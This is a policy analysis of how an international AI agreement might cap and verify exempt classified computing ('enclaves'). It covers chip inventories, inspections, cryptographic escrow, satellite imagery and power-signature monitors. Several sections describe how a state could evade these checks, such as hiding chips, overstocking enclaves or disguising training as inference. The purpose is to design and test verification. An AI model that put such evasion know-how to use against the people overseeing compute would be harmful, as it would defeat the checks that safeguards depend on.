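MIRI investigated this weakness with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried. It then added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site in a distributed run needs enough memory to hold all or a large part of the model, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100, for example, has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed. About 50 A100s would fit under the original limit, but only 16 would fit under the new one.

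MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any of them might report the network. The estimate depends on extrapolation, but keeping so many people quiet would be difficult however efficient the training turned out to be.

This reasoning works less well for enclaves, because a state doesn't have to conceal their existence, and its technicians have security clearances and could go to prison for talking. A government with 500 exempt sites with 16 chips each would have 8,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year if it could link them efficiently.

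Sixteen chips are also far too few for military work. One copy of Llama 3.1-405B at 16 bits takes up 810 of the permitted 1,280 gigabytes, so a second would not fit. An intelligence agency would have to share that copy among all its analysts or let inspectors into a larger site. Applying the limit to classified computing would nearly abolish the exemption, and governments that wanted an exemption would reject the limit.

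Scher and colleagues defend strict limits by arguing that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and that setting the threshold too high would do much more harm than setting it too low. They regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. By that standard, inconvenience to intelligence agencies matters little. But their argument is about how much training to allow, and it supports a low aggregate cap about as well as a limit of 16 chips per site.

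### Plan A and the hidden half million

A much larger amount of unmonitored capacity looks tolerable in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.25% of the 200 million or so that exist worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of that worldwide total is used for AI research and development.

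The forecasters estimated how many chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if the effort began a year before the agreement and both governments acted competently. Their 80% range was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents given the scenario's total. The median was about 1.5 million before any allowance for later detection.

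They then used a model in which computing capacity is a main driver of AI progress, so a project with so little of it advances slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in this model, the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, likewise say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects.

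This is consistent with 500,000 chips being able to train Grok 4 in 29 days, because Plan A measures the covert project against everyone else. Monitored companies in the scenario keep training larger models, so by 2029 a copy of Grok 4 would give China little advantage. If an agreement stopped frontier training altogether, as the MIRI draft would, the monitored companies would stop advancing, and a covert project with the same chips could overtake them. A member of the AI Futures Project similarly said that a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a good deal if governments had dismantled the chip industry. A cap on exempt capacity that is safe under a managed slowdown could therefore be much too high under a halt.

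One reader of the scenario asked why the covert project takes more than ten years when, without an agreement, the leading companies would have been about a year from superintelligence. All the research is public, so the project could copy their methods. The reply was that the project lacks the computing power to use them as quickly. That may be right, but the whole estimate depends on it. If better methods matter more than the forecasters assume, the project could take much less than ten years.

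The assumed number of hidden chips might also be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, roughly 5% of today's total, to stay unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Plan A therefore assumes much better chip accounting by 2029. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the median is more than the covert project has in the scenario. But those chips were smuggled under export controls, when no inspectorate was tracking each one from the factory, so smuggling under an agreement should be harder.

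Plan A sends all chips to monitored data centres, so its estimate makes no allowance for exempt enclaves. Exempt chips would add to any the state had hidden. If negotiators could tolerate 500,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents and expected a rival to hide 300,000, they could exempt at most 200,000. Uncertainty about the number of hidden chips is therefore a reason for a lower cap on exempt chips, even if everyone believes the enclaves' declared inventory.

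### How many chips a military needs for inference

No government has published the number of chips it needs to run models on secret data, but a rough calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of the scale. Inference takes about two FLOP per token for each weight the model uses. If a million people each used 100,000 tokens a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token, the total would be 2 × 10²² FLOP a day. Chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed in inference than in training. At 10% of peak, the work would take about 2,300 H100s. An agency that wanted four times the average capacity for busy hours would need roughly 9,000.

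A cap based on runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would nearly allow this, but AI agents would need many more chips. An agent can work for hours without further instructions, reading files and checking its own output. If each person's agents used 2 million tokens a day, the million users would need about 46,000 H100s, even if the work were spread evenly over day and night. The same chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten months.

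Military demand could therefore exceed any cap chosen to limit training. A government asking for 46,000 chips might have honest reasons, but its rivals would still have to consider what else the chips could be used for. They could also reasonably ask whether all the work needs an exempt site. The Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil platform, for example, could run in monitored buildings.

### Fitting inference under a cap

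China would have little reason to accept a cap set as a percentage of each country's chips, even though such a cap may seem fair because larger economies and armed forces would get more. The stocks are very unequal. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 1% cap would have allowed it 20,000. If the American stock was about seven times as large, the same cap would have allowed the United States around 140,000, enough to match Grok 4's training compute in a little over three months.

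A percentage limit would also allow more exempt capacity over time, even as the safe amount fell, unless the agreement stopped the growth in computing capacity. The capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Allowing the United States and China the same number of H100-equivalents would be simpler and easier to defend, but the United States would find it harder to accept because it has more classified computing to give up.

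Chips designed for inference could ease the conflict. When a model writes text, its speed often depends more on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory than on how fast it can do arithmetic. A chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed could therefore serve many users while adding little training capacity. Bogaart and colleagues also report that improvements in inference can be much larger than the increase in raw FLOP per second suggests. This is one of the few trends that help the drafters, because under a cap on raw speed, a military could replace its chips and get more inference each year without gaining much ability to train.

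Inference chips can also contribute to training. MIRI added its memory limit because chips with a lot of memory and little speed are useful for distributed training. Developers also train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, and generating those attempts is inference. An enclave full of inference chips would be poor at training a new model from scratch but might be quite good at improving an existing one. A cap could therefore count inference chips at a reduced rate, but it shouldn't leave them out, and it should limit their memory as well as their speed.

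The most promising restriction is on links between chips. A group of 16 chips can answer a user's question without exchanging data with other groups, whereas a large training run needs all the groups to combine their results. An enclave with 8,000 chips could therefore divide them into 500 separate groups and lose little inference capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes hardware that limits how many AI chips an owner can connect, which could make the division harder to reverse than a rule about cables would.

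The links would have to be very slow. MIRI's 25 gigabits per second would let two groups exchange the weights of Llama 3.1-405B more than 300 times a day. Restricting them to one exchange a day would require a limit of about 75 megabits per second, which is plenty for text but too little for large amounts of surveillance video. Operators could also carry the weights between groups on portable drives. Training with such rare exchanges would probably be much less efficient, although nobody has measured the loss at frontier scale. Link limits are therefore worth adding to a low cap, but they are a poor reason to agree to a high one.

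A reasonable opening proposal might limit all of a state's enclaves to a total of about 8,000 H100-equivalents, divided into small groups with slow links, and lower that total on a fixed schedule. This would be nearly enough for the million users in the first example, but most work by AI agents would have to move to monitored buildings. The largest training run possible in a year would be about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a hundred times what MIRI's draft permits, so the proposal suits an agreement meant to hold back the frontier much better than one meant to stop training at 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is also less than 3% of the computing capacity that $9 billion would buy, so American intelligence agencies would have to open most of their new chips to monitoring or switch them off.

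## Declared chip inventories and what could be checked inside a classified site

A capacity cap depends on an accurate chip count, since a state could declare 8,000 H100-equivalents in its enclaves and keep 20,000 there. The other parties could estimate how many chips the state should have in total and check whether its declarations account for all of them. This requires no access to the enclaves but is imprecise. They could instead send in inspectors, whose count can be exact, but only for the chips the host lets them see.

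### The national balance

To check a declared chip inventory, inspectors add the chips a state has made and imported, then subtract those it has exported, destroyed and declared. The result should be zero if the inventory is complete.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made in the country | 400,000 |
| Imported | 5,100,000 |
| Exported | −300,000 |
| Destroyed | −200,000 |
| Declared at civilian sites | −4,930,000 |
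| Declared in enclaves | −20,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 50,000 |

The leftover 50,000 chips are less than 1% of those the state obtained, but two and a half times as many as it declared in its enclaves. Inspectors would know that these chips were unaccounted for, but not whether they were in an enclave holding more than its declared number, at an undeclared site, or in a distributor's warehouse that somebody forgot to list.

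A state that wanted to hide chips would have to falsify at least one of these entries. Production is hard to falsify because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could count chips at the factory. Inspectors could detect invented exports if the supposed buyer's country also kept a balance. Destruction is easier to falsify. If 5% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips failed each year, owners would scrap a million annually, and a state could report working chips as scrap and send them to an enclave.

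The IAEA has kept a similar balance for nuclear material for decades. At each plant, its inspectors take the opening stock of uranium or plutonium, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with the closing stock. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is seldom zero, because material sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 25 bombs, after a quarter of a century of operation. Officials blamed measurement errors and losses in waste, and a recalculation soon reduced the gap to 59 kilograms. Chips should be easier to account for, because inspectors can count them instead of measuring a liquid. But nuclear inspectors can usually start measuring when a plant opens, while companies had bought millions of AI chips before any inspectorate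 existed to register them.

New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is a better model for tracking individual objects. Every missile and heavy bomber under the treaty had its own identification number. The two governments exchanged full lists every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year to compare the numbers on the list with those on the weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

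A chip register could copy this procedure, but the same percentage error would matter far more. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, so a 5% error would have been 40 launchers and bombers. A 5% error on 20 million H100-equivalents is one million, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks. Inspectors would need records accurate to 0.04% to notice 8,000 extra H100-equivalents from the balance alone, which seems unachievable for chips that companies have already bought and resold. The balance could therefore reveal a huge hidden stock, but not an enclave that had doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 H100-equivalents.

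### How large real errors have been

Smuggling under American export controls is the best evidence so far of how many chips can be missing from records. Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China. They started with indictments and news investigations, which together alleged that smugglers had diverted about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that the authorities and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the traffic, with a median of about a quarter, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.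 Their median estimate was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other estimate starts with sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers, which they put at 38 to 150 in 2024, by plausible annual sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

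The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but they share some cases and both depend on guesses about what nobody saw. The width of the final range is more useful for chip accounting. The low and high estimates are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, more than 160 times a cap of 8,000. The median is only 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's, so an error that is small relative to the world total can be very large relative to a country's stock.

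Epoch AI's evidence includes something close to a real inventory check. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's machines, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap alone did not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

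An agreement should do better than this, because the importing state would itself have promised to declare its chips. Negotiators could also remove much of the initial error by letting states list smuggled chips without explaining where they came from. Washington would dislike rewarding smugglers, but leaving those chips hidden would be much more dangerous. The main reason for pessimism is that a government hiding chips could use its own customs service and secret budgets, which the brokers in Epoch AI's sources didn't have.

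### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres partly because a small AI site does not stand out. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A right to inspect every large data centre would also take inspectors into classified sites with no AI chips, because more than 80% of the power data centres use goes to work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart would still search for data centres, and think this might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

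Inspectors have even more reason to track chips going to an enclave, because they already know its address. If they track each shipment to the gate, they will know how many chips have gone in, which is probably the most useful thing they can learn without entering.

### Taking an inventory inside an enclave

The host begins by listing every chip, including spares in storage, with its model, serial number, server and position in the hall. Inspectors need the model to convert the chip count into H100-equivalents. The chips in Epoch AI's diversion cases averaged about 1.8 H100-equivalents each. If the agreement also limits memory or the links between chips, the list has to include those too.

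A serial number is weak proof of a chip's identity, since a state could copy it onto another chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest identifying each chip by a secret key stored in it or by a physical unclonable function, a kind of fingerprint that comes from tiny differences in manufacturing. Many AI chips already have some version of these features, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a capable state.

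The best time for the first count is before the hall goes into service, when a visit poses little security risk. Once an agency has loaded its intercepts, a foreign inspector with a device that queries chips is a security threat, so the host would have to shut down some machines and cover the rest under managed access. Nvidia now sells some of its chips in cabinets of 72, so 8,000 chips would fill about 111 cabinets. Before the hall opens, a small team could count these quickly, then open a few at random to check the contents. American agencies are planning halls for Grace Blackwell chips, which inspectors could count this easily only until the halls open.

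A single visit is a weak check. Epoch AI's smuggling cases include a $120 million order, even though an order that large triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Inspectors would therefore put tamper-evident seals on the cabinets and point cameras at the chips. Harack and colleagues also suggest acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors, which could detect someone moving equipment but not what the chips are computing. They think such monitoring need not affect the host's security at all if done correctly. That seems too optimistic for an intelligence agency, because a camera would also record who works there and when. The agency might accept seals, and cameras whose recordings stay in the building until both sides view them together.

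Checks on deliveries and removals have a good precedent. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller, but a useful number of them is still heavy. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 8,000 chips in their servers weigh about 130 tonnes. Inspectors at the freight entrance could therefore skip hand-carried bags and compare the chips in each crate with the declared list. If they had been there since the hall was empty, they would know what was inside without going in. This would not work for a hall that was already full or had a second entrance.

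An agency will not hand over failed chips that have held its secrets, but it could crush them at the gate while an inspector confirmed their identity. A dishonest host might present a long-dead chip under the serial number of a working one, so it is most important at this step that nobody can copy a chip's identity. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return when the host needs to replace failed hardware. If 5% of 8,000 chips failed each year, the host would need more than one replacement a day, so it would have to save up failed chips for a monthly visit and use declared spares in the meantime.

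### What sampling can find

Inspectors do not have to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and they check *n* chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips on a list are missing, checking 60 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing. The required sample depends on the fraction missing and hardly at all on the length of the list, so a small sample can be enough even for a long list. But the percentage can mislead, because 5% of an enclave with 8,000 chips is 400, whereas 5% of a country's 5 million civilian chips is 250,000. Inspectors would have to check about 1,900 civilian chips to have the same 95% chance of noticing that 8,000 were missing. That is still manageable, though the chips would be scattered across the country.

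The formula assumes that the host cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose, that the host cannot show them the same chip twice, and that each choice is independent. If the host removes chips a cabinet at a time, checking 60 chips in one cabinet is hardly better than checking one.

A more basic problem is that inspectors in an enclave need to look for extra chips rather than missing ones. Chips missing from a commercial data centre are alarming because they may have gone to an enclave. But a state that declares 8,000 chips in an enclave and keeps 20,000 there can produce any chip on its list, so it will pass however many of the listed chips inspectors check.

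To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to choose places to search instead of list entries to check. They could pick rooms from a floor plan and compare everything in them with the list. But if the host has put all the extra chips in one of 40 rooms, inspectors must search 38 rooms to have a 95% chance of finding them, and the host will have plausible reasons to keep several locked. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power that the listed chips should use with what the site actually draws. Another 12,000 H100s would add at least 12 megawatts, which should be obvious in a building that holds only AI chips of one type, but much less obvious in one that also holds older chips and many ordinary computers.

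If the state took the extra chips from civilian data centres, checking a sample of the chips listed there should reveal that some are missing. If it never listed them, inspectors outside the site could detect them only at the freight gate or through the national balance, and 12,000 chips are too few to show up in the balance. A state planning to overstock an enclave would therefore do better to use smuggled chips than registered ones, and would want to install them before inspectors arrived at the gate.

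### When the number itself is secret

Even an honest count could help a rival estimate how many intercepts an agency can process or notice that a new programme has begun. The host could instead declare only a total for all its enclaves, as paragraph 14 allows for submarine fuel. Inspectors could compare that total with a cap, but they could not check it by sampling, because it lists no individual chips to match with the hardware.

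Harack and colleagues describe a technique called cryptographic escrow that could keep the list secret while letting inspectors test it. The host writes a record for each chip, adds a long random number, and uses a standard mathematical function to turn the result into a short code. It gives the other party the codes and keeps the records. Nobody can work out a record from its code, and the host cannot change a record without changing the code. Inspectors pick some codes at random. The host reveals those records, the inspectors recompute the codes to confirm that they match, and the host shows them the chips. Opening 60 records out of 8,000 would reveal less than 1% of the list.

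The number of codes would still reveal the number of chips. The host could hide it by adding blank entries, but inspectors would then waste part of their sample on blanks and would need separate proof that the number of real entries was below the cap. Cryptographers know how to prove such statements without revealing the number, but someone would have to design a version for chip inventories that both governments trusted.

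Escrow can also delay disclosure. An army might open its 2027 list in 2030, when many of the chips would be close to obsolete, and later agree to shorter delays. Harack and colleagues warn that an escrow could contain a lie, which might go undetected for a long time if nobody opened any entries. Even a list that passes every check may be incomplete, because a chip the host left off has no code for inspectors to pick.

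### Keeping AI chips away from other secrets

Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make all these visits easier. Harack and colleagues give the same advice, arguing that an inspector who walks past AI servers learns little of value, while a glimpse of an advanced weapon can do real damage. Scher and Thiergart also recommend housing AI chips separately from other computers, so that inspectors could interpret the power readings and an emergency shutdown would not stop unrelated services.

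Housing chips apart from other classified work is cheap if planned before construction and expensive afterwards. Some American plans in 2026 instead proposed putting data centres on military bases and commercial AI hardware inside sealed intelligence facilities. But even an intelligence agency, whose main secret may be the data on the chips, could put the chips in a plain building and connect them by an encrypted line to its analysts, archives and antennas elsewhere. Inspectors could then count the cabinets without encountering analysts or their screens.

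Harack and colleagues also recommend research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before a military moved them to a secret location. A military that fears giving a rival a list of targets might prefer this to a fixed site. But inspectors could not check a container again without learning its location, unless the military brought it back to them. Live monitoring might also reveal the location, because a rival can sometimes locate an object from precisely timed measurements of sounds or electromagnetic pulses around it.

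### Monitoring the work instead of exempting it

An inventory cannot show what the chips are doing, so Harack and colleagues consider monitoring secret computing instead of exempting it. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that checks under an agreement might have to include that work. Their ideal is a computer that keeps its owner's work secret but lets the owner prove afterwards exactly what it did. They know of no existing system that achieves this, but they describe two designs that might come close.

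In both designs, hardware in the host's data centre produces codes for the programs, data and results as the chips work, much like the codes in an encrypted inventory. The host gives the codes to the other party and keeps the original files. Later, it sends the originals to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and inspected together. Software there confirms that the originals match the codes, tests them against the rules, releases only the answer (for example, that no training run exceeded the limit) and then deletes them. One design produces the codes with confidential computing in the AI chips. The other uses new equipment on the network cables between machines, so it could also cover older chips.

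An intelligence agency would have great difficulty using the neutral data centre, because it would have to send intercepts, or models trained on them, to a building that its rival had helped to design. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which confidential data would never leave the host's site, even in encrypted form. The rival would pick some of the codes at random, and the host would feed the matching originals into an isolated checking system. This design requires more physical access, with continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, sensors for stray radio and sound signals, and occasional inspections of the monitoring equipment. It would therefore be little improvement for a state that wanted an exemption to keep foreigners out.

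Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of hardware check: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. In principle, each could verify compliance on its own, and a cheater would have to defeat every one installed. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a violation has a 20% chance of escaping one mechanism and a 5% chance of escaping another, so it has only a 1% chance of escaping both. This assumes the mechanisms fail independently. In an enclave they might not, because the host controls the building, guards and electricity supply, and could attack both mechanisms at once.

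According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to develop or identify suitable taps and sensors, build small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and design tamper-proof enclosures for servers. They also need a way to prove from intercepted traffic that the chips ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the hardware checks until there is substantial progress. Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work might be enough to verify rules on data-centre computing at scale.

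A simpler method from Scher and Thiergart may suit enclaves better. Inspectors would read the code once, while the model worked on harmless material such as questions about sport, and record the chips' power use and network traffic. Instruments would then check that the chips kept behaving the same way, without inspectors seeing the secret material. The host might be able to disguise training as inference by slowing it down. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, so slowing training to match inference would only double the length of the run. That is close to the 93% extra computing that the best concealment needed in the power-meter experiment, and a state with time to spare could accept the delay.

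Inspectors would also have to return whenever the work changed significantly. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models in 2026, for example, would have required new measurements for nearly everything on its classified networks. The readings are also a risk. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when confidential computing is on. Averaging the readings over longer periods is safer for the host but makes it harder to tell training from inference.

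Scher and Thiergart also describe operating licences, which would make a chip stop after a fixed amount of computing unless a regulator renewed its permission. Officials could deliver the renewal on a portable drive, so licences would work on networks with no outside connection. They would directly limit how much an enclave could compute in a year. But a military is unlikely to let foreign officials switch off its computers in a crisis by withholding a file, and today's chips are probably not secure enough to enforce a licence against their owner.

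Security agencies would have good reasons to refuse even the less drastic devices. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not prove that its monitor did nothing but monitor. The *system overview* therefore assumes that a state will not trust any chip it did not make, and proposes that several independently sourced devices compute the same codes and compare the results. That protects against false readings, but the host would still have a rival's device on a cable that carried its intercepts. Harack and colleagues report that no civilian AI data centre is believed able to withstand serious attacks by a state with strong cyber forces. Agencies rely on isolation for that reason, and it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify a completely isolated site.

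False alarms would also be a problem. The *system overview* points out that a mismatched code could result from cheating or from a cosmic ray changing one digit in a computer's memory. The parties would need an agreed procedure for finding out which had happened, and in an enclave each further step would require the host to reveal more.

Governments could accept different arrangements for different classified sites. An agreement could count an enclave's chips in full towards the cap if the host allowed only an inventory, and at a reduced rate if it also accepted working monitors. A military that wanted more chips for inference would then have a reason to allow monitors in its less sensitive data halls, and engineers could test the monitors there. Harack and colleagues suggest limiting the number of exemptions at the start and tightening them over time. The parties could tie that tightening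 to tests of the monitors, so that the cap remained the main safeguard while the monitors were easy to defeat.

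## Signs that could reveal a shift, and how much they prove

A government that moves restricted training into an enclave needs chips, electricity, money and skilled people, and outsiders can see traces of each. Almost every trace also has an innocent explanation. For example, a new substation beside an intelligence site could power a forbidden training run or a growing number of analysts using AI agents. Nobody has observed such a shift, so we can only guess how much more often each sign below would appear during one. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as how accurately satellite images show the size of a data centre and how well electrical readings distinguish training from inference.

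### Departures from monitored sites

Inspectors have their best access at civilian data centres, so they might notice something leaving before anyone noticed it arriving at an enclave.

| Sign | Who could see it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leave the site | Inspectors with cameras and a chip register | A sale, a repair or a move to another declared site |
| Chips retire unusually fast | Inspectors who keep the register | A faulty batch or an upgrade |
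| A developer cancels a large computing contract | The cloud company and its lenders | A cheaper supplier, a failed model or a lack of money |
| Chips stand idle | Inspectors with power meters | Late customers, cooling faults or a shortage of electricity |

Missing chips are the strongest of these signs, because an owner who moved them legitimately can show where they are now. If the chips never reached their declared destination, the main innocent explanations are theft and bad bookkeeping.

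Retirement rates are harder to interpret. If 5% of chips fail each year, a data centre with 20,000 would retire about 1,000. Chance alone would rarely change that by more than about 60, so 1,500 retirements would need another explanation, which could easily be a bad batch or an upgrade. Inspectors would learn more by watching the owner destroy the chips than by analysing the rate.

Cancelled contracts and idle chips could reveal a shift if a state moves the work but leaves the civilian chips behind. Both are weak evidence, since AI companies often change suppliers and a state could rent the idle chips to somebody else. A large declared run that stopped just below the training limit would be more suspicious, because a classified enclave with a copy of the weights could finish it. But developers also stop disappointing runs. Inspectors could at least check whether the weights had left the building.

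### Construction, heat and cables at enclaves

Observers already know where an enclave is, so they can concentrate on its size and growth. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes similar work on large commercial data centres. Its analysts look for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the fans and measure their width to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much electricity the computers use. Air-quality permits also help, because diesel generators normally need one that gives their number and capacity.

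Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power supply to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. Analysts obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, where their estimates were almost exact. Where the reference value was less certain, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, but they had tuned the model partly on the same data. They have also made large mistakes, such as calculating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had misidentified the coolers.

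On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The analysts concentrate on the largest sites and often start from company announcements or news reports, so this share is not a detection rate. Enclaves pose a harder problem, because Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious external fans. Amazon also runs most of the American intelligence agencies' classified cloud, so the cooling method may work worst on the classified sites where it would be most useful.

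Larger sites are also easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection on the researcher Joshua Clymer's tests of an image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, whereas cooling towers become economic at about 5 to 10 megawatts. If an enclave grew from 8,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents, its power needs would rise from about 8 megawatts to about 20, and the extra cooling plant would probably be visible. Growth from 8,000 to 11,000 would be undetectable because it falls within Epoch AI's margin of error.

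Electricity is also an imperfect measure of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* credits a Chinese data centre with 170 megawatts but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, about half what Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio would suggest, mainly because its Huawei chips do less computing per watt. A state could double an enclave's capacity by replacing such chips with better ones, without changing the cooling plant.

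The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains through two examples that satellite images are much better at showing construction than work inside a finished building. In April 2025, a company in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structure of its Ajman data centre was complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame didn't seem close to completion until August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permission for 15. In both cases, analysts could compare the images with a public claim, but they would have much less to check if a military announced nothing.

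Satellite images can show some signs of activity. In Epoch AI's *satellite explorer*, analysts judged that a building at the Huawei site was operating in August 2026 partly because coloured smears in the image suggested that cooling fans were turning. Thermal images could show more. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells them, released one of a bitcoin mine in Texas and advertised it as revealing the activity inside (SatVu, 2025). This was a vendor's demonstration without an error rate, and heat does not prove that a building is training AI, since bitcoin mining also produces plenty of it. In an enclave, the heat could come from inference. Repeated images might help distinguish the two if inference drops when the enclave's users go home, but AI agents that work overnight would remove that difference.

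A state that wanted to split a training run between enclaves might also lay fibre links. Observers could photograph the trench while it was open, and a telecoms company might know who ordered the cable. But a trench for a cable carrying surveillance video would look the same, and a photograph can't show how much data the cable will carry.

### What power readings show about the work

A meter on the electricity supply can provide better evidence of what chips are doing, either at a monitored site or in an enclave whose host accepts one. During training, a chip repeatedly pauses its heaviest arithmetic to update the model's weights, which causes a recognisable dip in its power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI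 models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not used to develop it.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. Tested on each disguise without prior examples of it, the software caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. The most effective disguise mixed brief adjustments to a small set of weights with a lot of ordinary inference, and the software caught only 48% to 88% of that training. Adding a rule specifically to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

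*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors. These readings require no probe, but they pass through software that a dishonest operator controls. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and looked for departures from that baseline. This method requires no examples of cheating, so it suits inspectors who cannot predict how a state will disguise its training.

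| Study | What it measured | Sample | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own sensors | 93 training, 40 inference and 19 other workloads | 98% accuracy | Caught 43% of the best-disguised training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 1,610 recordings | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | 23.4 hours | Caught all 188 hidden episodes | Caught none with a badly set baseline |
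| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power use of a whole site | 200 simulated traces of each kind | Caught at least 96%, with 1% false alarms | Caught 27% of five-minute periods |

In Kimpson's test, the monitor usually raised an alarm within three seconds and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 8,000 chips, each with its own probe, would produce about 900 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and react only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run. Nobody has tested this on a large cluster. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and the whole-site results come from simulations.

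Other work can also look like training when power use is measured across a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that processing a large batch of documents can produce a similar regular rhythm in power use, and so can a chip's power controls. An intelligence agency processing a month of intercepts might therefore be flagged even though it isn't training anything.

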